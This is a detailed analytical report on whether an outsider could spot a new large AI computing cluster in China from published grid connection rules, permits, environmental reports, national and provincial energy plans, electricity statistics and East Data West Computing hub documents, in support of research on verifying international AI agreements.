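# Published and closed grid planning records in China: could an outsider spot a new AI computing cluster?

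## How large computing loads get power in China, and who keeps the records

If a company planned a 300-megawatt (MW) AI cluster in China, which documents would record it, and who could read them? Here, a cluster means one AI computing site, or adjoining buildings run as one site. A 300 MW cluster running at full load all year would use about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours, as much as nearly 900,000 households, based on the household rate in China Daily's *NE China's first UHV power corridor exports over 300 billion kWh* (2026).

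State-owned companies run China's power grids, and no one has identified a public queue of large customers waiting for power there. An outsider, meaning an analyst who uses only what anyone may lawfully read, has to look for a new AI computing cluster in permits, energy plans, statistics and company filings. Some of these records are published, and others are closed, meaning that a grid company or an authority holds them and does not release them.

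The question comes from research on verifying international agreements about AI. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring among ten methods for detecting violations such as unauthorized data centers. It would use either grid data obtained through espionage or devices that measure activity on the grid. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also list power grid analysis, but they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found power monitoring in five.

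Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring as something a state can do alone, but Koopmanschap and Barten object that it requires the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an adversary. Public documents avoid this problem because anyone can read them without stealing them or asking for them. They may also reveal a facility earlier than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable for facilities above 10 MW, but images show a building only after construction starts, and some permits are issued before then.

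### The authorities and the grid companies

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central government's planning ministry. It writes the national rules on how customers get a power supply and on the energy-saving review, the official check of a project's expected energy use before construction. The National Energy Administration (NEA), which works under the NDRC, supervises power supply companies through its regional offices. It does this under the State Electricity Regulatory Commission's *供电监管办法* (2009), a set of supervision measures that the NDRC revised in 2024. Provincial governments, with the cities and counties below them, handle most of the paperwork for individual projects.

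Two national companies run most of the grid. An undated and fairly old official list, *电网企业名单*, shows five provincial companies under China Southern Power Grid (Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan) and State Grid subsidiaries across nearly all the rest of the country. It also includes fifteen local independent companies, some of which may no longer exist. *供电营业区划分及管理办法*, the rules on power supply areas in force since July 2024, allow only one supply organization in each licensed area, so for almost any address a single company holds the customer's file. The same rules let the authorities designate a supplier for users with special political, military or security needs, so a military cluster could have a different supplier from the usual one for its area.

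The Inner Mongolia Power Group is the most important of the local companies for computing. According to the Inner Mongolia government's 2016 pilot plan for power-sector reform, *内蒙古自治区电力体制改革综合试点方案*, the company supplies eight prefectures in the west of the region, while State Grid runs the grid in the four eastern ones, Chifeng, Tongliao, Hulunbuir and Hinggan. Hohhot, the regional capital, and Ulanqab are not among those four, so Inner Mongolia Power supplies both.

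The plan is ten years old, but two documents from 2026 are consistent with it. China Daily identifies State Grid's subsidiary there as State Grid East Inner Mongolia. The Inner Mongolia Department of Ecology and Environment's *关于内蒙古能源阿拉善右旗100万千瓦风储基地保障性项目配套220千伏切改工程建设项目环境影响报告表的批复* (2026), an approval for a 220-kilovolt line, is addressed to Inner Mongolia Power's branch in Alxa, at the region's western end.

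Some very large computing sites therefore lie outside both national grid companies. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates their size partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus of the data center company VNET has 221 MW of IT power, the part of a site's power that reaches the computing equipment, and projects 700 MW for the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Hohhot has 170 MW now and projects 351 MW for early 2028. An outsider who searched only the publications of State Grid and China Southern would be looking at the wrong companies for both campuses.

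### What an outsider may want to learn, and in which units

An outsider looking for a cluster needs to find out five things: whether it exists, where it is, how large it is, when it will run, and what it is for. A single record may answer only some of these questions. For example, Ulanqab's statistics bureau reported that internet data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85.2% from a year earlier (Caixin, *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse*, 2026). An outsider can tell from this figure that Ulanqab has a large computing load, but cannot attribute it to any one of the 84 data center projects the city had attracted by the end of 2025.

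Purpose is the hardest of the five to infer from electricity use. AI computing draws a high load that varies little between day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, for 10 MW loads, that size alone does not identify a facility as AI-specific. There are fewer candidates at 300 MW, but their comparison includes American cryptocurrency mines of up to 500 MW.

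Size is a different problem because Chinese documents express it in many units. The table applies each unit to a cluster with 300 MW of facility power, which is all the power the site draws, including for cooling.

| Unit | Value | For the 300 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 万千瓦 (ten thousand kilowatts) | 10 MW | 30 |
| 万千瓦时 (ten thousand kilowatt-hours) | 10 MWh | 262,800 a year at constant full load |
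| 亿千瓦时 (hundred million kilowatt-hours) | 100,000 MWh | 26.3 a year at constant full load |
| MVA (megavolt-ampere) | at least 0.9 MW at the required power factor | up to 333 in use |
| Standard rack | 2.5 kW by the usual convention | 100,000, if 250 MW is IT power |
| Ton of coal equivalent | about 8,140 kWh by heat content | 323,000 a year at constant full load |
| P (petaflop per second) | 10¹⁵ operations per second | depends on the chips |

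万千瓦 measures power and 万千瓦时 measures energy, and confusing the two makes any estimate wrong. Average power is energy divided by hours. Ulanqab's 4 billion kilowatt-hours over the 4,344 hours in the first half of 2026 correspond to an average of about 920 MW. Installed capacity in the city must be higher, since no site runs at full load all the time.

That 920 MW is facility power, because the meter counts the cooling too. Epoch's 221 MW for the VNET campus is IT power. Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power power usage effectiveness (PUE). At an assumed PUE of 1.2, the VNET campus would draw about 265 MW, and the 300 MW cluster would have 250 MW for its computers.

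Transformers are rated in MVA. The NDRC's *供电营业规则* (Power Supply Business Rules), in force since June 2024, require a customer of this size to keep its power factor, the share of apparent power that does useful work, at 0.90 or more during the grid's peak hours. A 300 MW load therefore needs at most 333 MVA of transformers in use. Installed capacity can be much larger because data centers keep spares. If each of two transformers could carry the whole load, the substation might have 667 MVA, and anyone who mistook that for the load would estimate the cluster at twice its true size.

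A standard rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kW. A cabinet of AI servers can draw many times that, so a project with 100,000 standard racks may contain far fewer cabinets. If a document counts racks without giving the power per rack, readers can only guess the project's total power.

"P" is a worse guide to power demand because it measures computing speed, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and official statements often omit the precision. Lian (2026) puts Hohhot's computing capacity above 125,000 P, with 96% of it, or about 120,000 P, for AI. An Nvidia H100, a common reference chip, does about one P in 16-bit arithmetic and needs about one kilowatt, so providing that AI capacity with H100s would take about 120 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Hohhot campus works out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the same capacity would need about 250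 MW.

### From site choice to energization

A large customer passes through roughly seven steps. The order can vary, and some steps overlap.

| Step | Main documents | Who holds them | Normally published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site choice | Investment agreement, land papers | Local government, developer | Agreement no, unless a party announces it; land sales usually |
| Project filing | Filing entry with project code | Local approval authority | Usually, as a short entry |
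| Energy-saving review | Energy report, review opinion | Provincial or national reviewers | Report no; opinion in some places |
| Connection application | Application, equipment list | Grid company | No |
| Supply plan | The grid company's written reply | Grid company, customer | No |
| Substation construction | Environmental report, design drawings | Environmental authority, grid company | Environmental report yes; drawings no |
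| Energization | Inspection report, supply contract, meter data | Grid company, customer | No |

The project filing (备案) is the entry a developer makes with the local authorities before building something that needs no formal approval. It is useful to outsiders partly because it comes with a code they can search for in other documents. *中联绿色大数据产业基地三期220kV变电站项目* (2026), 山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司's environmental report for a substation at a data center park in Datong, Shanxi province, lists the same string as the project code and the filing number. The string begins with 2412, which in the usual format stands for December 2024, so the project seems to have entered the official system about nineteen months before the July 2026 report.

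The timing of the energy-saving review (节能审查) is more firmly fixed. Under NDRC measures in force since September 2025, a developer may not start building until the project has passed the review, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) applies this rule to projects in the region. Companies need the review opinion before construction, while government-funded projects need it earlier, before they submit their feasibility report.

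A project's size determines who reviews it. The Zhejiang government's *浙江省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法（征求意见稿）*, a provincial draft, makes the province responsible for projects that use 10,000 tons of coal equivalent or more a year, and the province delegates the smaller of these to cities. By heat content, 10,000 tons a year is a constant load of only about 9 MW. Projects in "key sectors" that use 500,000 tons or more go to the NDRC. The 300 MW cluster uses 323,000 tons by heat content, but for this threshold the draft takes the higher of two conversions, and the other one counts the coal that a power station would burn to make the electricity. At about 0.32 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the rate in China Daily's figures for coal saved, the cluster uses some 830,000 tons. The NDRC would therefore review a cluster this size if data centers count as a key sector.

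Published results of later checks can identify projects whose review papers stay closed. The Beijing Development and Reform Commission's *2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*, a list of spot checks on reviewed projects, names several data center projects and the companies behind them.

The connection application (业扩报装) is the customer's request to the grid company for a power supply of a stated size. Under the NDRC supply rules, a high-voltage customer submits proof of identity, property papers for the address, the project's approval documents and a list of electrical equipment. Because the approval documents are required, a formal application should come after the project filing, although the customer and the grid company may well talk before that.

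The company may tell a customer to wait if there is still too little capacity after it has shifted other loads, or if the government restricts that type of project. These notices are the closest thing to a queue in the Chinese rules, and each goes to the customer concerned. The company has to publish its policies, procedures, service standards, fees and complaint channels, but not these notices. The supervision measures of the State Electricity Regulatory Commission also require it to make application details and progress easy to look up, but only for customers.

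The supply plan sets out how the grid company will serve the site. The company must issue it within ten working days for a customer with one high-voltage source, or twenty for a customer with two, and must explain any missed deadline. A high-voltage plan lapses after one year unless the customer has begun building its own electrical works, though the company can extend it by up to another year. These rules appear to let a developer hold a plan for at most two years without building anything, so a recent plan would be fairly good evidence that a project is still active, but outsiders cannot see these plans.

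A cluster of this size becomes hard to keep off the published record at the construction stage, because a high-voltage substation needs an environmental report before anyone builds it. Under the NDRC rules, any customer at 110 kilovolts or above counts as the end of a line and has its own terminal substation. One such environmental report, also from Datong, is 火山云（大同）科技有限公司's *火山云太行算力中心项目二期扩容220kV输变电工程* (2026), for the second-phase expansion of a computing center. It gives the company's name, the project code, the substation's coordinates and the route lengths. The site is to start on a temporary 0.5-kilometer connection to an existing line, then move to a permanent 21.5-kilometer line from a 500-kilovolt station that is still being planned. The grid companies' own lines go through the same procedure, so an outsider may also find a cluster through their reports. Disclosure is uneven, though,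 and the coordinates and contact details have been removed from the public version of the other Datong report.

The customer also gives the grid company drawings, including a map of the load, its composition, the main equipment and the wiring of the high-voltage installation. An outsider could answer most of their questions from these drawings, but the grid company does not release them.

The published papers give much more warning of a new cluster when it has to wait for a new public substation than when it needs only its own. A machine-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China’s AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026) gives eight months for building a data center and three to five years for a substation. The second figure presumably refers to the public grid, because the 山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司 report allows six months for the customer's own 220-kilovolt substation. Where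 the surrounding grid has spare capacity, a cluster could be running well under a year after its environmental report.

Once the works are finished, the grid company has three working days for each inspection and, after a pass, three more to install the meter and connect the supply. The company and the customer sign a supply contract based on the application, the supply plan and the inspection report, so one file holds the complete history of the connection. The company then meters the site's consumption and charges for capacity by either the transformers installed or the highest demand. It also keeps an industry classification for each customer.

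The NEA's regional offices have powers to obtain this material that outsiders lack. They may demand documents from the supplier, inspect its premises and copy files, and the supplier must link its relevant information systems to the regulator's.

The file also has gaps. Where state policy permits, the NDRC rules let a customer near a power station take its supply directly from the plant, and Wasil and colleagues list putting a data center inside a power plant among the ways to evade energy monitoring. The rules also let a site's operator apply for power for the whole site and pass it on to the users inside. Epoch AI thinks the chips at VNET's Ulanqab campus may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If VNET applied for the supply under its own name, Inner Mongolia Power's file could record the load exactly without naming ByteDance.

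## What energy plans and electricity statistics reveal

A grid company opens a file on a customer when the customer applies for power. Energy planners start years earlier, so a plan that named a future load of 300 MW would give an outsider the earliest possible warning. In 2026 the central government issued three documents that deal with the power needs of computing: an action plan on AI and energy in the spring, a five-year energy plan in June and a five-year plan for the power system in August. Electricity statistics cover a site only after it has begun to use power. They could confirm a cluster that the plans did not mention, if one site is large enough to change the total noticeably.

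### The national plans

The NEA released the energy plan for 2026–2030, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), on 25 June. It is the first national energy plan to use the term "computing power" (算力), according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan*, which cites a Shanghai financial newspaper. Ma (2026) writes in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* that officials often mentioned data centers in the previous plan but treated them as infrastructure to build. He argues that they now treat computing as an electricity load they have to plan for and connect to clean energy.

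The energy plan contains no figure for computing load, so any detailed planning for it happens somewhere else. The plan's table of twelve indicators runs from generating capacity to international patent applications, and none of them concerns computing. The text mentions computing in five places, always in general terms. Officials want regions rich in energy to develop computing alongside power generation, and they want computing centers to build green direct connections, which are dedicated lines from a wind or solar plant to a customer. They also want to coordinate the siting of large wind and solar bases with the hubs of East Data West Computing, the national program that steers data centers to eight regions. The closest the plan comes to a regional allocation is a provision on all energy use, which says the eastern regions should meet 70% of the growth in their consumption from their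 own production.

The same document names individual gas stores, such as Shengping at Daqing, and individual coal mining areas, and it gives both ends of new power lines, such as the one from Guangde in Anhui to Pingyao in Zhejiang. A simple explanation for the missing computing sites is that energy officials plan what the energy industry will build, and data centers are customers of that industry. Secrecy about energy infrastructure is a poorer explanation, because the document gives so much detail about that infrastructure.

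That explanation works less well for the power system plan, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (2026), because it has figures for another group of customers. The NDRC and the NEA announced the plan on 3 August, according to the China Securities Journal. They expect the charging network to support more than 110 million electric vehicles by 2030, and set targets of over 40 million charging points and 50 gigawatts (GW) of charging load that the grid can adjust. The plan's sixteen indicators include no such figures for computing. A box on microgrids calls for "a batch" of joint computing and power projects in the hubs and other areas chosen for such projects, but gives no number or specific locations. Another passage commits planners to ensuring reliable supply for computing facilities and planning computing and power projects together.

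Here too, officials name power projects at an early stage. The power system plan lists four links between regional grids that are to go ahead, three more to prepare and several others to study, and names the provinces at both ends of each. These links serve whole provinces, so none of them points to a particular customer. The plan also sorts regions by the minimum share of their wind and solar power they must use (95%, 90% or 85%), but the box doesn't list the regions in each group. A list of the regions in the 85% group would have been more useful to an outsider. Ma finds China's largest concentrations of data centers in the regions that waste the most renewable power, so the list would suggest where to look for new ones.

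The copy of the power system plan on a district government's website in Yueyang, Hunan province, has no annex, but a longer internal version could exist. The plan also refers to a national scheme for power flows that it does not reproduce, and it makes provincial energy authorities responsible for local implementation. Load figures for individual sites could be in the national scheme or in provincial records.

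The third document is the National Development and Reform Commission and others' *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), or the "AI plus energy" action plan. It is dated 8 April, but the authorities issued it on 8 May, according to the newspaper China Energy News, so outsiders saw it a month after that date. The newspaper counts 29 tasks and reports goals for 2027 and 2030. The goals are qualitative, such as having a first version of a safe, green and economical energy supply for AI by 2027.

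One task is to set standards for planning the power supply to computing facilities. China Energy News lists what the standards should take into account, including the size of the connection, the grid voltage, the local share of wind and solar power and the type of computing. To apply the standards, officials will need these facts for each site, so they will collect much of what an outsider wants to know. It is unclear whether they will publish any of it.

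In the action plan, officials also say they want pilot projects that pair AI computing facilities of a million kilowatts (1 GW) with their own energy systems, according to China Policy's *the AI+ energy action plan*. That is more than three times the size of the 300 MW cluster. The pilots are to go to "regions with conditions", according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026), a machine translation that misidentifies one of the four issuing bodies. It names no regions, but an outsider can watch for provinces that announce they have won a pilot.

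### Why a cluster may be missing from every plan

A developer can build a data center in about eight months, so most of the clusters that will open in 2029 or 2030 may not even have been proposed when officials wrote the five-year plans.

Some data centers may be missing from the plans partly because the grid companies don't know about them. Wang, Han and Wei (2025), in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers*, describe how several agencies oversee data centers in China while the grid companies are often left out of early planning. Authorities frequently approve projects before anyone has planned the grid for them. The grid company typically gets involved only when the customer wants a connection, and then relies on the demand the customer declares, without details such as the number of racks or the type of cooling. Even someone with access to a grid company's internal five-year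 plan might therefore not find a particular cluster in it.

Planners also have reason to distrust the load figures developers give them. Yue Hao, a senior engineer at Jibei Electric Power, the State Grid company for northern Hebei, reports that data centers in the north-west reach only 30% of their planned load by their fifth year, according to China Policy. A plan that listed every declared load would therefore overstate demand by many megawatts. For an outsider, a published load figure, where one exists, is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

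### A plan from Chongqing

Provincial documents are the natural place to look for more detail. Chongqing, a province-level municipality, issued a plan for a "new energy computing hub", *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), on 15 June. The plan is marked for public release. Its main computing target is 100,000 P (petaflops) of AI capacity by 2027, with no figure in megawatts.

At the two conversion rates used above for Hohhot, 1 and 2.1 kilowatts per P, Chongqing's computing target would require roughly 100 to 210 MW of IT power. The 300 MW cluster, with 250 MW of IT power, could therefore meet the target for the whole municipality of some 30 million people. The estimate is rough because the target is given without the type of chip or the precision of the arithmetic.

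The computers may not be in Chongqing. The target covers capacity that the city can schedule, and the Chongqing plan includes a program to bring in computing from Xinjiang, in China's far north-west. The city supports companies that help build a "Chongqing (Xinjiang) computing base", including a cluster of ten thousand chips or more. The base's electricity use would appear in Xinjiang's statistics, but this clue to its existence is in a document from a city more than 2,000 kilometers away. An outsider who searched only Xinjiang's plans could miss it.

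The phrase "ten thousand chips" is also a weak guide to a cluster's size. At one to two kilowatts per chip, ten thousand chips need only 10 to 20 MW. Officials could use the same phrase for a 300 MW cluster, which might hold well over 100,000 chips.

The warning time is also short, at eighteen months from June 2026 to the end of 2027. Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where Ma finds the largest concentrations of data centers, have more reason than Chongqing to plan for computing's power demand in megawatts. An outsider cannot tell from Chongqing's example alone what those two regions publish.

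### How much electricity computing uses

The most official total for computing centers' electricity use in 2025 is 170 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), from a report that the NEA commissioned, *中国“人工智能+”能源发展报告2026*. The People's Daily, which covered the report on 27 May 2026, applies the figure to all computing centers in the country but does not define the term. It also reports 42 clusters with ten thousand chips or more, without giving their names or sizes.

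China Policy repeats the 170 TWh figure and puts it at 1.6% of national electricity demand. Dialogue Earth cites the same percentage from the Shanghai newspaper. Both are consistent with the NEA's figure, so they are probably not separate measurements.

Other totals for 2025 are higher. Brokers quote about 193 TWh, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, is credited with 196 TWh, which is 26 TWh, or 15%, above the NEA's total. Reconciling the three figures requires knowing what each one counts. A total will be higher, for example, if it includes cooling, or if it covers small server rooms in offices and factories as well as dedicated data centers.

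Wang and colleagues explain why such totals disagree so often. They cite estimates of global data center electricity use in 2020 that range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The lower figure happens to match CAICT's number for China alone in 2025. Analysts make these estimates in two ways, each with its own errors.

The first way is to start from the equipment, multiplying the number of racks by the power per rack, by how heavily operators use the servers, and by PUE. Wang and colleagues report that the use of IT equipment varies from under 10% to almost 100%, and PUE from about 1.1 at the largest sites to over 2.0 at small ones. Errors in these inputs compound. If the true average PUE in China were 1.4 and an analyst assumed 1.5, the mistake alone would add about 12 TWh to a total of 170. Many inputs also come from the operators, some of whom may underreport their consumption to save money or avoid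 regulators.

The other way is to start from electricity meter readings, which are more reliable, but someone has to decide which meters belong to data centers. A server room in an office building often shares a meter with the rest of the building. Official statistics often put data centers into broad categories such as information technology or commercial use.

Neither metering problem should affect a 300 MW cluster much, because it has its own substation and meter. But an outsider sees only a total, and uncertainty about thousands of small sites can hide one large one.

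### How fast it is growing

The People's Daily reports that electricity use by computing in the eight hubs grew by an average of 39.5% a year over roughly the past three years. The average was 33.3% in the hub around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, and 66.5% in Inner Mongolia. If these are compound rates, consumption rose to 2.7 times its earlier level across the hubs, 2.4 times around Beijing and 4.6 times in Inner Mongolia.

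China Policy gives "near 40 percent" as the growth rate of the national total, which looks like the hubs' rate applied to the whole country. The People's Daily calls the hubs the main source of growth, so computing elsewhere has probably grown more slowly. Projecting the national total at 40% a year would probably overestimate it.

A different series covers internet data services, an official industry category. The category's electricity use grew 44% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, while total consumption grew 5.2%, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026). The category may not match the NEA's "computing centers", since a telecom company's data center, for instance, might count as telecommunications. Dialogue Earth also doesn't give the amount of electricity behind the percentage, so the two series are hard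 to combine.

Forecasts vary even more than the totals. China Policy reports that Wang Hongzhi, the head of the NEA, expects computing to use 800 TWh in 2030, about twice CAICT's middle scenario of a year earlier. Reaching that from 170 TWh would require growth of 36% a year. Dialogue Earth cites a similar projection from the Shanghai newspaper, with growth of more than 100 TWh a year and a 6% share of national consumption. These numbers appear in coverage of the energy plan, but not in the plan itself.

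### Whether one site would show

If the 300 MW cluster runs at 70% of its facility power on average, it uses 1.84 TWh a year (300 MW × 0.7 × 8,760 hours), which is 1.1% of the NEA's 170 TWh.

The total is too imprecise to reveal a change of this size. The lowest and highest estimates for 2025 differ by 26 TWh, which is about as much as 14 such clusters would use. Even the NEA's own figure seems to be rounded to the nearest 10 TWh, or the use of about five clusters. The quarterly growth rate would barely change either. A new cluster would raise it from 44% to about 45%, assuming internet data services used the 170 TWh about evenly across the four quarters.

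The annual total also comes out late. A cluster that started up on 1 October 2025 would have used only 0.46 TWh by the end of the year. If the NEA keeps to the same schedule, it will publish the total for 2026, the cluster's first full year, in May 2027, about twenty months after the cluster started up.

City statistics are a better place to look, and Ulanqab has a figure of 4 TWh for internet data services in the first half of 2026. The table compares the cluster's electricity use with this figure and with the national ones, assuming either 70% load or the 30% that China Policy reports for data centers in the north-west.

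| Published figure | Size | Cluster's share at 70% load | Cluster's share at 30% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity use in China, 2025 | about 10,400 TWh | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Computing centers in China, 2025 | 170 TWh | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Internet data services in Ulanqab, first half of 2026 | 4 TWh | 23% | 10% |

Electricity consumption in Ulanqab grew by 85.2% in a year, from 2.16 TWh to 4 TWh. One cluster would be easy to spot if nothing else there were growing, but to estimate how many new clusters the 1.84 TWh increase implies, an outsider would have to assume how much of it came from existing sites.

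If electricity use at the existing sites had not grown, the increase would equal the use of two new clusters at 70% load. If it had grown by 44%, the industry's national growth rate in the first quarter, 0.89 TWh would remain, almost exactly the use of one cluster at that load. If it had grown by 66.5%, Inner Mongolia's average in the earlier years, only 0.40 TWh would remain, which is less than half the use of a cluster at 70% load, or the use of one cluster at about 30%. The published figure is consistent with all three cases, and the increase could also come from dozens of smaller projects among the city's 84.

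The same reasoning gives a rough limit for other regions. A new cluster adds 1.84 TWh to a region's annual consumption, which stands out only if the error in the outsider's growth forecast is smaller than that. If the forecast is accurate to within 10 percentage points, the cluster stands out only where computing used at most about 18 TWh the year before. If it is accurate to within 20 points, the limit is about 9 TWh.

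Most provinces probably fall below both limits. Dividing 170 TWh equally among the 31 provinces and regions of mainland China gives 5.5 TWh each, and a new cluster would raise such a province's consumption by a third. But computing is concentrated in a few places. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, will use about 8 TWh in 2026 if the second half of the year matches the first, and the region also has the campuses around Hohhot. A provincial figure would therefore be least useful in Inner Mongolia, which is one of the most likely places for a new cluster. An outsider needs figures for single cities there, or preferably for counties.

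Electricity statistics that are not broken down by industry are of little use for spotting the cluster. *能源供需结构优化 节能降耗成效显著*, from Chongqing's statistics bureau, reports that the city's power plants generated 121.1 TWh in 2025, after average growth of 7.6% a year. The cluster would use about a fifth of one year's growth. But the city can import electricity, so its power plants need not generate more to supply the cluster, and the cluster might not affect the figure at all.

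Green direct connections create a similar problem. China Policy describes a computing base in Ulanqab, run by the company Zhongjin Data, that is designed to use 2.1 TWh a year. That is an average of 240 MW, close to what the 300 MW cluster would draw at 70 or 80% load. A dedicated 300 MW wind, solar and storage station supplies around 40% of the base's electricity, about 0.84 TWh a year. A statistics office working only from the grid company's sales would record just the remaining 1.26 TWh, making the site look much smaller than it is. The 300 MW here is the power station's capacity, which is a poor guide to the size of the data center.

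The Zhongjin base shows that figures for single sites can appear in company statements and trade reporting even when official statistics give only totals. Government inspections may produce more of these figures. On 11 May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added computing facilities to the industries whose energy use it inspects, Dialogue Earth reports, and its plan promotes online reporting of the results. If local authorities published those results by company, as Beijing does with its spot checks on energy-saving reviews, an outsider could search for the companies named.

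Wang and colleagues would go further and have every new data center register its rated IT power, rack count, cooling type and floor area, with a direct link to its meter. They think this register would eventually let governments publish the energy use of data centers, as they do for other industries that use a lot of energy, such as steel and cement. They add that few such schemes have succeeded in China, even though two companies run most of the grid.

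For existing sites, they propose that grid companies use AI to recognize data centers by their high, steady load. Studies they cite distinguished data centers from other buildings with more than 85 to 90% accuracy. An outsider could not use this method because it needs the meter data. It may also become harder to apply as the "AI plus energy" action plan takes effect, because officials want data centers to use more power when it is cheap and less when it is scarce. The Zhongjin base already moves AI training to midday, when solar output peaks, and China Policy puts its flexible load at more than 30% of capacity.

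Finally, the figure for Ulanqab includes a cluster only if the customer is classified correctly. A site owned by a telecom company, a car maker or a university might be counted under its owner's industry. Even a 300 MW load would then be missing from the only published figure in which it would be large enough to notice.

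## What the East Data West Computing program discloses

City statistics are useful only to an outsider who already knows which cities to watch. The hub program, East Data West Computing (东数西算), helps narrow the choice because officials use it to steer large data centers to particular districts. In the founding plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), officials sought to balance supply and demand across the country and already warned against a rush to build. The program will probably keep producing documents for some years because the national five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues it, as Wang and Wu (2026) report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*.

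The NDRC announced the Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou hubs in December 2021 and the other four in February 2022, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's economic planners launch four more national data center clusters*. The eight hubs contain ten data center cluster zones, the smaller areas where developers should build.

| Hub | Data center cluster zones |
|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
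| Yangtze River Delta | The delta's integration zone, around Qingpu in Shanghai; Wuhu |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger, including the Jining park in Ulanqab |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

### The conditions for each hub

The NDRC, the NEA and two other central bodies approved the hubs by letter. The NDRC posted the approval document on its website, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*. The letter for Chengdu–Chongqing sets a minimum average rack use of 65% and a maximum PUE of 1.25, as the Chongqing Daily reported in *成渝地区全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点建设启动* (2022). It also calls for a marked rise in the use of renewable power but gives no figure. The newspaper's report doesn't include total power or rack numbers, or mention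 individual projects.

The starting areas, where construction in each zone begins, are the most useful detail for locating a site. Chongqing's are Shuitu in Liangjiang New Area, the Bishan part of the city's science park, and an economic development zone. The Tianfu zone's are Shuangliu, Pidu and Jianyang, which are entire districts or cities around Chengdu, so an outsider would still have to search more than a thousand square kilometers. News about energy-saving reviews can narrow the area further. Seetao, an infrastructure news site, reports that twelve data center projects in the Zhangjiakou zone have passed this review since 2024, all of them in Huailai county.

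The PUE limit can help an outsider estimate a site's size, but only if another source gives the site's power. If a site with 300 MW of facility power meets the limit of 1.25, at least 240 MW reaches its computers. The target for rack use is less helpful because a site can meet it with servers that do almost no work. The Beijing government's glossary of data center terms defines rack use as the number of racks in use divided by the total.

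Two provincial governments in the west steer large data centers into the zones. Under the Gansu government's *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022), new data centers of 3,000 standard racks or more should in principle go to the Qingyang zone. The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) sets the same threshold for the Horinger zone. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 3,000 racks come to 7.5 MW, so the 300 MW cluster is more than thirty times the threshold. However, the penalty for building elsewhere is mild, and a company with enough money could accept it. A developer in Gansu loses local land and tax incentives, and one in Inner Mongolia loses the support that the policy offers.

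The 2.5-kilowatt convention does not hold everywhere, either. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) published a list of proposed data centers with the company, address, rack count and design power of each. The first four entries each have 3,000 standard racks and a design power of 18 MW, or 6 kilowatts per rack. An outsider using the 2.5-kilowatt figure would estimate less than half the design power of each. The list also shows that a Chinese authority can publish the design power of named projects.

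A later condition concerns green power. Chongqing wants new data centers to get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, and Inner Mongolia has set the same share. At 70% load, the 300 MW cluster would need about 1.47 TWh of green power a year. The station at the Zhongjin base in Ulanqab supplies about 0.84 TWh a year from 300 MW of capacity. At that rate, the cluster would need about 525 MW of wind and solar capacity. A new plant of that size with a single customer would be a strong lead. But data centers can also buy green power on the market or buy certificates, which need not leave any trace near the site.

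### Chongqing's plan and its draft

Chongqing's June 2026 plan gives no megawatts and names no sites or operators. It gives only the number of operators, which should rise from five in 2025 to ten in 2027. The plan lists 30,000 P of computing capacity achieved in 2025 and sets targets of 50,000 P for 2026 and 100,000 P for 2027. The 50,000 P increase planned for 2027 equals roughly 50 to 105 MW of IT power at the conversion rates used earlier.

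If a 300 MW cluster opened in Chongqing and joined the city's scheduling system, the published result for that year should far exceed the plan. An outsider could notice the excess only after the cluster had started up, and could not tell from the number whether the machines were in Chongqing or Xinjiang.

An earlier draft, the Chongqing Big Data Development Administration's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, contains more detail than the final version. Its target is slightly higher, at 110,000 P. It names the three starting areas and gives them priority, whereas the final version drops the names and supports building in the south-east and north-east of the municipality, where green power is plentiful. The draft also describes the arrangement with Xinjiang as a shop in front and a factory behind. Chongqing would have the shop and hoped for national support to build the factory in Xinjiang "and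 other places", so the wording does not limit the search to Xinjiang. An outsider should therefore save consultation drafts, which may contain details that officials later remove.

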